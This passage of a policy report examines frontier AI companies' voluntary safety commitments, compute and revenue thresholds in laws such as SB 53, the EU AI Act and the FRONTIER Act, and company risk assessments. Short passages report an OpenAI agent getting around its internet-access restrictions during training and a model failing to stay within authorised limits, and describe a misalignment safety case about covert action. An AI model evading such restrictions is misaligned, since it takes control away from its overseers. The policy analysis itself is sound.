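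The four positions differ in how much control Tarn would keep after a bad test result. If its staff found that the model could help someone attack a power grid, a voluntary system would let Tarn decide whether to tell anyone. A publication and reporting law would make it disclose a summary of the risk but let it decide whether to release the model. A regulator with powers of access could check Tarn's account of the danger, and a government with the power to stop models could overrule a decision to release. People who trust companies more than officials will want weaker government powers than people who worry more about competition between companies than about politics. Their choice should also depend on how well companies have kept voluntary promises.

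## Whether companies have kept their voluntary promises

Companies have been making public promises about frontier AI since July 2023. Most of the leading developers have published the documents they promised, though some did so late. Promises that could keep a company from releasing a model have lasted less well, and four of the leading developers have weakened or dropped a pledge to stop if a model became too dangerous. Other promises, such as guarding models against theft, are hard for outsiders to judge.

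### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) was the first comprehensive check of the 2023 commitments. Nine more companies had joined the original seven by July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point for each question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

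The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The average understates how the frontier developers did, because the group included companies such as Salesforce and Adobe, whose main business is other software. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%.

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell them. They did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores, since the other five companies got at most two-thirds each. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their 2024 agreements with its testing centre. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, which is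 surprisingly low because companies have to publicise a reward scheme for it to work.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that had excellent security but sensibly declined to describe it would score the same as one with no security. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The scoring was generous in other places. For example, Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

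The study also can't show whether the companies would have done the same things without the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such promises on what they did about each one. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the Accord's four layers include such a report.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check because it was due by the Paris summit of February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the few days before the summit or as it opened, and xAI's was only a draft. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported the following week that most of the 16 original signatories had not fully kept the promise.

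Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025, 12 of them had published a framework, including Nvidia, which missed the deadline. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

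Publishing a framework keeps only part of the promise, because the companies also agreed to state the point at which a risk would become intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure severity.

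The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since other dangerous industries have had decades to develop their methods. But Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company could reach 54%, three times the median, just by copying the best existing practice on each criterion, so the field's youth doesn't fully explain the scores. The study covers only what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires.

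### Grades for openness and safety

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual report, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were most secretive about their training data and computing. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31.

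The researchers changed the questions in 2025 and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. The index also covers many things that no company had promised to disclose, so it is better evidence of how much companies choose to disclose than of whether they kept their promises. Stanford University (2025) reports that the best companies scored around 75 and the worst around 15.

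The AI Safety Index comes closer to testing whether companies have kept their promises. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report.

The institute is not neutral either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that it has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received an F, told Axios that the method penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The complaint may be fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no framework.

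| Company | White House commitments: score from Wang and colleagues | Safety framework promised at Seoul | Overall grade from Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | C+ |
| Google | 77% | Published | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | Published | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | Published | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | Published | D+ |
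| IBM | 53% | Summary of existing practices only | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | Published after the deadline | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published, at first as a draft | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not published | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Did not sign | Not published | D- |

### Late and missing system cards

In the White House commitments, Google and OpenAI promised to publish a report on each significant new model they released. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model at the time, in March 2025 but did not publish a system card for about three weeks. The company described the early release as experimental. The commitment set no deadline, so Google could claim to have kept it, but people used the model during those weeks without the information the report was supposed to give them.

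The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The commitments applied to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and its 2023 competitors as examples. GPT-4.1 was stronger than GPT-4, but by April 2025 OpenAI had even stronger models, so whether the company broke its promise depends on whether "current" refers to 2023 or to the time of release.

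xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a system card in late August. It had never signed the White House commitments. At Seoul it had agreed to be open about how it carried out its commitments, as the law firm Freshfields summarises them, but this set no date for a report on each model. xAI's delay was therefore a departure from industry custom more than a clear breach of a promise.

### The pledge to pause

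Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to stop training more powerful models if it didn't have adequate safeguards ready for their abilities. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight later versions. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now commits only to consider a pause, and the decision depends partly on what its competitors do. The company also turned other requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow if other companies don't.

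Anthropic's main reason was that a careful developer might make the world less safe by stopping while others carried on, because the least careful companies would then set the pace. It also argued that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model was dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards, and that one company might be unable to implement some of those safeguards alone. It had hoped governments would act in the meantime, but they had moved slowly. The new policy added regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases.

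The argument about competitors is partly right, since a company that falls far behind loses influence over how others behave. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. The pledge was valuable because it would apply when stopping would hurt Anthropic's business. A pledge that lapses if competitors carry on would rarely apply. One of the index's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

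Other companies have made similar changes. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled its earlier commitments to pause, and that Meta has weakened its own. Stelling and colleagues warned in 2025 that several companies measured their risks relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. They also found that companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the changes were sensible.

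These companies revised their policies in advance, which made them less likely to openly break a promise to stop. The Seoul commitments are harder to revise. In Seoul, all four companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. Making a pause depend on what competitors do is hard to reconcile with that agreement.

### The pauses of 2026

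Some of the same companies stopped part of their work in 2026 without a government order. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training, until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

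In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during a training run. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

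Amodei promised in the same month to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. The value of these promises depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see. On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

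These decisions probably cost the companies a good deal. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the most impressive, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch over its own test results when SB 53 would not have forced it to. Anthropic's delay shows it was still willing to slow down alone nine months after it dropped its pledge. Supporters of voluntary commitments can fairly cite both decisions.

However, OpenAI's August pause followed an attack that the public already knew about. The European Commission had also just gained its enforcement powers, so legal pressure may have contributed. The companies decided for themselves how long to pause and what repairs were sufficient, and outsiders know about the pauses mainly from the companies' own statements. Others also can't easily rely on restraint that a company hasn't promised. If Tarn stopped training for six weeks this year, its competitors and the government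 would have no reason to expect it to do so again.

The companies' support for a wider pause has similar limits. By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But none of the companies committed to stopping first, and the Future of Life Institute notes that their proposals would take effect only if several companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped together on terms they could verify.

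### What a law would cure

Promises fail partly because their wording is vague, companies are competing, and no one checks whether they are kept. A law that requires only publication and reporting would deal well with late or missing documents but do much less about the pledges to pause.

The disputes over GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro arose because the companies' promises were vaguely worded. A law can prevent most disputes of this kind by defining which models it covers. If a developer released a model without the report that SB 53 requires, California could point to the law's compute threshold and wouldn't have to argue about what a word like "current" meant in a voluntary promise.

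But SB 53 lets companies write their own frameworks, so their commitments can still be vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies qualify important decisions, including whether to pause, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". They add that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53. Tarn could promise to "consider" a pause, do so briefly, and then decide against it. To prevent this, a legislature would have to write at least some of the rules itself.

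Competition explains much of the retreat from the pledges to pause. Anthropic gave it as a reason, and the other companies' frameworks refer to it too. A law can remove this pressure if it requires every developer to hold back dangerous models, because Tarn would no longer lose customers to a less careful company by doing so. SB 53 makes Tarn's competitors publish their frameworks, but it doesn't make them hold back a dangerous model, so Tarn would face almost as much pressure as before to release its own. Binding safety standards or a government power to stop models would do more. Even then, an American law would have little effect on a developer that built and sold its models only in China, and companies could repeat Anthropic's argument about foreign competitors.

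Outsiders can't tell whether companies have kept some of their promises, because nobody has the job of checking. One is the 2023 promise to share information about risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared information about threats and vulnerabilities under a later agreement. The Forum did not say which companies had shared what. The companies may have kept the promise fully. Requiring them to publish the details could help attackers, so the better remedy is an official or auditor who can examine the information in confidence. The EU and Illinois have both passed laws providing for outside checks of this kind.

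None of this quite explains why Mistral and Zhipu published nothing. They had made a clear promise with a public deadline, and METR checked whether they had kept it, but they faced no penalty for breaking it. A fine for missing the deadline would be the obvious remedy, but California could impose one only on a company above its computation and revenue thresholds, which Mistral may not reach.

### Companies that ask for binding rules

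Several developers now say they want binding rules, as OpenAI did when it asked California to strengthen SB 53. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed that the law require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. It would also require independent tests, after which the government could block an unsafe model. He also proposed embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", minimum safety thresholds, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company used a powerful new model to develop its successor.

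A company that wants to be careful has an honest reason to ask for such rules, because they would stop less careful competitors from gaining an advantage. But the Associated Press reported on 4 December that it was unclear how much oversight the companies would accept, and some critics doubt they want much.

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, a legal research group, called Amodei's essay very good but argued that people should judge Anthropic by its lobbying. He said the company had supported only one federal bill, its own October draft. Common Dreams reports that this draft would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block models that don't pose an imminent catastrophic risk. Bullock concluded that Anthropic wants to automate AI research with as little democratic oversight as possible, and said he expects it to keep opposing strong laws.

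Other critics worry more about the rules' effect than about the company's motives. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the proposed waiting periods were too short to prevent AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

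Bullock also proposes settling the question of motives by writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supports it. Congress could start from the SAFE AI Act, which already contains several of the measures Amodei wants, and Anthropic could show how serious it is by taking a public position on that bill.

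## Which companies and training runs should be covered

If Congress defined the law's scope too narrowly, even strict rules could miss a dangerous model, and a developer such as Mistral could still publish no safety framework. Too broad a scope would require university laboratories and small firms to file reports about models that pose little danger. Most lawmakers have based coverage on how much computation a developer uses to train a model, and many have added a test of the company's size.

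### Estimating training computation

A developer can estimate the computation for a training run before it starts:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, mostly its weights. Tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training data. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any one token, so only these "active" parameters count.

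Suppose Tarn plans to train a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens. The run would take about 6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the 10^26 threshold in most US laws. With 16 trillion tokens, it would take about 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold.

The formula works well for models whose developers publish parameter and token counts. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists the same figure.

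Someone who doesn't know a model's design can estimate the total number of operations from the hardware. If Tarn uses 30,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run will take about 98 days, which fits a start in March and a finish in June. An official could check Tarn's figure against its chip records or cloud bills.

Outsiders often don't know a model's design or the hardware used to train it. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates the training computation from the model's test scores, using models with known totals as a guide. When it tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold. Regulators therefore need either an honest figure from the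 developer or the power to check the developer's figure.

### Why lawmakers chose this measure

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, give several reasons for using training computation. A developer can estimate it before training, and an official can verify it afterwards. It also tracks cost, so a high threshold leaves out academics and small companies without needing a special exemption. If Tarn rented its chips for $2 an hour each, its run would cost about $140 million, which a developer would have to plan for.

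The early timing matters most for reporting duties. Tarn's managers can do the calculation in January, but they can't test the model for dangerous abilities until it exists. A law triggered by test results therefore could not require advance notice of the training run.

Computation also roughly tracks capability. Models trained with more of it generally perform better, and new abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly. Pistillo and colleagues want regulators to use a computation threshold to pick out models for closer examination, and to update it as the technology changes. They don't claim that computation measures danger.

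Some of the companies also favored the idea of a computation threshold. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that international oversight could start from a threshold of capability or of resources such as computation. Microsoft suggested that month that a computation threshold might be "the best option on offer today".

### The thresholds so far

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first computation threshold with legal force. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, because a small specialised model could still be dangerous. Companies also had to report computing clusters that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations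 in less than 12 days.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to turn this into regular reporting. Every quarter, companies would have told the department about any training run above the threshold that was under way or planned to start within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer its questions. Under such a rule, officials would have known about Tarn's run before it began in March, which California's law doesn't ensure.

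The department had not adopted the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. A month later xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates to have exceeded the federal threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, in Article 51 of the AI Act, is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Tarn would have to give notice early in 2027, once it had settled on a design it meant to sell in Europe.

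A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. This lets officials deal with a small but dangerous model, but only if they know about it.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations when Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The version that the legislature passed that summer added a requirement that the computation cost more than $100 million. It also applied to companies that further trained a covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

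When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, though it drops the cost test and adds a revenue test for the heavier duties. SB 53 demands much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, so leaving out a small model or covering a harmless large one does less damage.

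South Korea also chose 10^26, in the decree that implements its AI Basic Act. In China, a group of scholars proposed a law in 2024 that would identify important models by computation, parameters or scale of use.

### How many models cross the thresholds

Epoch AI's list of large models, which runs to about mid-2025, contains 33 that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP. Only two have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch AI marks as speculative. These counts are uncertain because eight of the 33 have no numerical estimate, and Epoch AI names another 22 models that might also have crossed the EU's 10^25 threshold.

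Whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP determines whether some companies are covered. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of California's. On that estimate, Mistral has to assess systemic risk under EU law, but California's SB 53 would require nothing of it unless it had trained another model with much more compute.

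More recent numbers are projections. In May 2025 Epoch AI expected about ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, it projected about ten in its more cautious scenario and about 80 in its most aggressive one. These figures count each new training run once and ignore later versions built on it. They also leave out models that companies never reveal, which may be the ones officials most need to hear about.

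A regulator might struggle with 200 models, but they would come from far fewer companies. The 33 models on the 2025 list came from 12 developers. A duty that a company meets once for all its models, such as publishing a safety framework, will therefore stay manageable for longer than a duty to examine each model.

### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. A common estimate for language models is that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a level of performance that first took 10^26 FLOP would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. At the same rate, a company in early 2027 could match Grok-3's original performance with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the US threshold.

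The largest training runs are growing as chips improve and companies spend more on them. Epoch AI's middle projection is that the computation used in the largest run will grow by a factor of 4.6 each year. If that held from Grok-3 onwards, the largest run in early 2027 would use nearly 10^28 FLOP, and a model at the US threshold would use about a hundredth as much.

Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are far behind the best, while missing models that would once have worried everybody. Raising the threshold excludes more of the unremarkable models, but also more of the dangerous ones.

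Which mistake matters more depends on the danger. If officials mainly fear abilities that nobody has seen before, they should watch the largest runs, where new abilities will probably appear first, and a rising threshold makes sense. But if they fear help with biological weapons, the threshold would have to fall as efficiency improved, because a model that can give such help is no safer when it takes less compute to train. If efficiency tripled every year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 after five years. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above 10^23 in 2025, so a regulator that kept lowering the threshold would soon be supervising a large part of the industry.

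OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was the stronger model, but outside researchers think OpenAI used less computation to train it, because it put more effort into post-training a smaller base model. If they are right, a threshold between the two would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one. Outsiders also can't be sure whether GPT-4.5 exceeded the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but an error of the usual size could put the true figure above the threshold.

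Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, accounts for much of this progress. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count it towards the total, but it complicates the calculation. Suppose Tarn had used 16 trillion tokens to stay under the threshold. If the model then wrote a trillion tokens of practice answers, that would take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on all of them would take another 6 × 10^24. The total would rise to 1.04 × 10^26, and the model would cross the threshold during post-training in the summer, months after notice of the main run would have been most useful.

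Neither law counts the computation used to run a finished model. A model uses about two FLOP per active parameter for each token it reads or writes. A 1,000-token answer from Tarn's model would take about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, and a million tokens of reasoning on a hard problem would take a thousand times as much. The extra reasoning can make the model much more capable without changing its training total.

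Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, creates another gap. Tarn could pass on some of its large model's abilities to a model with 100 billion active parameters by training it on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP and falls below every major threshold. The EU partly closes this gap, because the AI Act's recitals count the computation used to generate training data. If Tarn's large model had generated 3 trillion of those tokens, that would add another 6 × 10^24 FLOP and take the small model over 10^25. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered distilled models whose computation cost more than $5 million.

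A compute threshold can still identify most of the companies at the frontier, because they still carry out enormous training runs. It is much less reliable for deciding which of their models need a report. If a law's duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, even a company that it already covers would have no duties for a stronger successor trained with less compute than that.

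### Covering companies instead of models

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating each developer as a whole. They argued that much of the risk comes from how a developer behaves across all its work, including how it protects its secrets and uses models internally. They suggested that a law could cover any company that spends more than about $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

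A threshold based on a company's AI spending would cover GPT-5 and distilled models, since a company couldn't escape its duties by making a model smaller. It would also suit duties that apply to a whole organisation, such as protecting whistleblowers. However, companies may spend a billion dollars on AI that poses no catastrophic risk, such as systems that recommend videos or steer cars. Legislators have mostly combined company and model thresholds, covering only companies that train a very large model and are also rich or spend heavily.

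| Law or proposal | Test of the model | Test of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs | None |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, for the heavier duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Over 10^26 operations | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue *and* at least $1 billion in AI spending for "large" developers; more than $5 billion *and* at least $10 billion for "very large" ones |
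| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in computing costs | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | "Very large" models | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue *or* over $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

Revenue is easy to check because companies already keep accounts for tax authorities and investors, but some of the risk arises before a company has anything to sell. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have required safety frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, ArcaMax reported. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft, unlike the state laws, also included a revenue threshold in its definition of a "frontier developer". A well-funded laboratory with no products on sale could therefore have trained the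 most powerful model in the world without being covered.

The AI Kill Switch Act would leave a different gap, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers a system if its operator offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. On a literal reading, Tarn's new model wouldn't be covered at its release in October 2027, because it had earned nothing in 2026. The government would gain the power to shut the model down only after it had been a commercial success for some time.

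Spending is a better early sign of risk, because a laboratory has to pay for chips and staff long before it has customers. But spending is harder to define, so the July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act counts money that goes into developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. It also includes spending by the company's affiliates, so Tarn couldn't avoid coverage by paying for the training through a sister company.

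Spending tests also go out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that money went to serving customers and might not count under the FRONTIER Act, but a leading company could still reach the bill's $10 billion mark in much less than the three years allowed. Inflation in the industry would also gradually bring smaller developers into the top tier.

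A law could instead cover models based on their capabilities. This would be the most direct test of danger, and it would cover an efficient model from a small company. An early version of SB 1047 took a similar approach by including models that could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. But a company would have to test its model before it knew whether the law required testing. Companies and officials would also argue about which tests to use. Capability works better as a criterion at the next stage, after regulators have used computation or spending to identify the companies that must carry out tests.

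### Three developers under the rules

Two more invented companies show how much the rules differ. Lind sells AI models in Europe and California and earns $200 million a year. Training its best model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Harrow is a Californian research laboratory that has spent $4 billion over three years, mostly on chips. Training its model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times as much as Tarn's. Only Harrow's own staff use the model, and Harrow has no revenue. Tarn earns about $10 billion a year and has spent more than $20 billion on AI over three years.

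| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn | Yes, with a presumption of systemic risk | Yes, as a large developer | Yes, in the top tier |
| Lind | Yes, with a presumption of systemic risk that it can dispute | No | No |
| Harrow | Probably not until it offers the model in the EU | Yes, but without the heavier duties | Yes, but only in the lowest tier |

Tarn is the easy case, and all three sets of rules treat it similarly. Whether Lind should be covered depends on which legislature chose the right compute threshold. If training efficiency triples each year, Lind's model could be about as capable as one trained with 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP two years earlier, yet Lind would have to report it only to European officials, not American ones. Lind could fairly reply that other companies' models are much stronger by now, and that the paperwork would be a greater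 burden for a company of its size than for Tarn.

Harrow is the most worrying of the three and faces the lightest duties for its size. Under SB 53 it would have to report critical safety incidents, but it wouldn't have to give California a safety framework or regular summaries of risk from internal use, even though its model is used only internally. Harrow also wouldn't have to publish a report about the model until it released it.

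The FRONTIER Act would improve on the June draft by covering Harrow. A company enters the Act's lowest tier, which has no revenue test, when it starts training a model above the threshold. Harrow would have to report incidents, and the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order against its model. But the framework, the annual audit and the register would not apply to Harrow, because the "large" tier requires $1 billion in spending and $50 million in revenue, and Harrow has spent $4 billion but has no revenue. If it signed a research contract worth $51 million, all three would apply, even though its model would be no more dangerous.

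Harrow is not far-fetched. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

The revenue condition seems to add little for a company like this. A revenue test is supposed to protect small firms that can't afford lawyers and compliance staff, and a laboratory that has spent $4 billion can afford both. Anthropic's framework handles the case better. According to Baker Botts, it would cover a developer of very large models if either its annual AI revenue passed $500 million or its annual research spending passed $1 billion. Harrow spends about $1.3 billion a year, so it would come under the full set of duties if more than $1 billion of that counted as research. Lind would still be exempt.

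### Who can change the thresholds

Any threshold will go out of date, so it matters who can change it and in which direction. The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold to keep pace with better algorithms and hardware. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them. Ziosi and colleagues include the question of which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53.

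The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising them or leaving them unchanged. A new threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after its final publication.

This seems inconsistent with the instructions in the same section. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and must take into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are mainly a reason to lower the computation threshold. If the 2029 review found that models of Lind's size could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, the criteria would justify a threshold below 4 × 10^25, but the Under Secretary would have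 to leave it at 10^26 and ask Congress to amend the law.

A reasonable argument for the restriction is that an agency that could lower its own thresholds could extend its authority to hundreds of small companies without a vote in Congress, which would make it hard for start-ups to plan. Legislators could address much of that concern by limiting how far the agency could lower the threshold, or by letting the Under Secretary designate individual models after publishing evidence of danger, much as the European Commission can. Either option would let the agency respond to a dangerous small model without waiting for a new statute.

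It is unclear whether Trahan's revision will change this. Lau and colleagues' summary of Politico's account of the revision doesn't mention the thresholds. Trahan issued a section-by-section description on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that the bill's text had not yet been published. Until it is, the July wording is the only legislative text available, and under it the thresholds can only rise.

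## What regular risk assessments tell a regulator

Officials who regulate an AI company have to decide how far to rely on its own risk assessments. Documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 suggest that regular assessments are useful for working out what to ask a company. The assessments are a much weaker basis for deciding that a risk is acceptable, because the company chooses the tests, interprets the results and withholds some of the evidence.

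### What a useful assessment contains

A reader can check an assessment only if it sets out the harm, the level of ability that would make the harm likely, the tests, the safeguards, the reasoning that connects them, and the remaining doubts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, covers all six for the risk that the model could help a team develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

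| Part | What Anthropic wrote about Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Harm | A well-resourced team develops and uses a new weapon that could cause a catastrophe |
| Threshold | The model can replace the rare, world-leading specialist such a team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Tests | Two automated tasks on designing RNA and predicting which virus shells will assemble, plus a small protein-design experiment |
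| Safeguards | Filters, controls on who can get exemptions, and protection against theft of the weights |
| Reasoning | Opus 5 matched the stronger Mythos 5 on the automated tasks but did worse on open-ended work, so it stays below the threshold |
| Uncertainty | Even experts struggle to get a model's best scientific work out of it, and short tests may miss general gains in usefulness |

The reasoning depends heavily on a protein design experiment. Anthropic had each model plan a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first try and none on its second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

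An official who read only Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 5 wouldn't know that it relied partly on three runs. Anthropic also skipped trials with human experts on the grounds that Opus 5 did not advance beyond Mythos 5. That reasoning is a little circular, since the trials could have helped show whether it did. Officials who read the full reasoning could reasonably ask for a dozen more runs.

### Safety cases

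A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writer states the main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together support it, and gives the evidence for each. British offshore oil operators have had to submit safety cases since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded and 167 people died.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains something very similar for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Eight claims support the overall judgement, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the faults Anthropic knows about should cause little harm, and that severe hidden faults affecting all of a model's behaviour are very unlikely.

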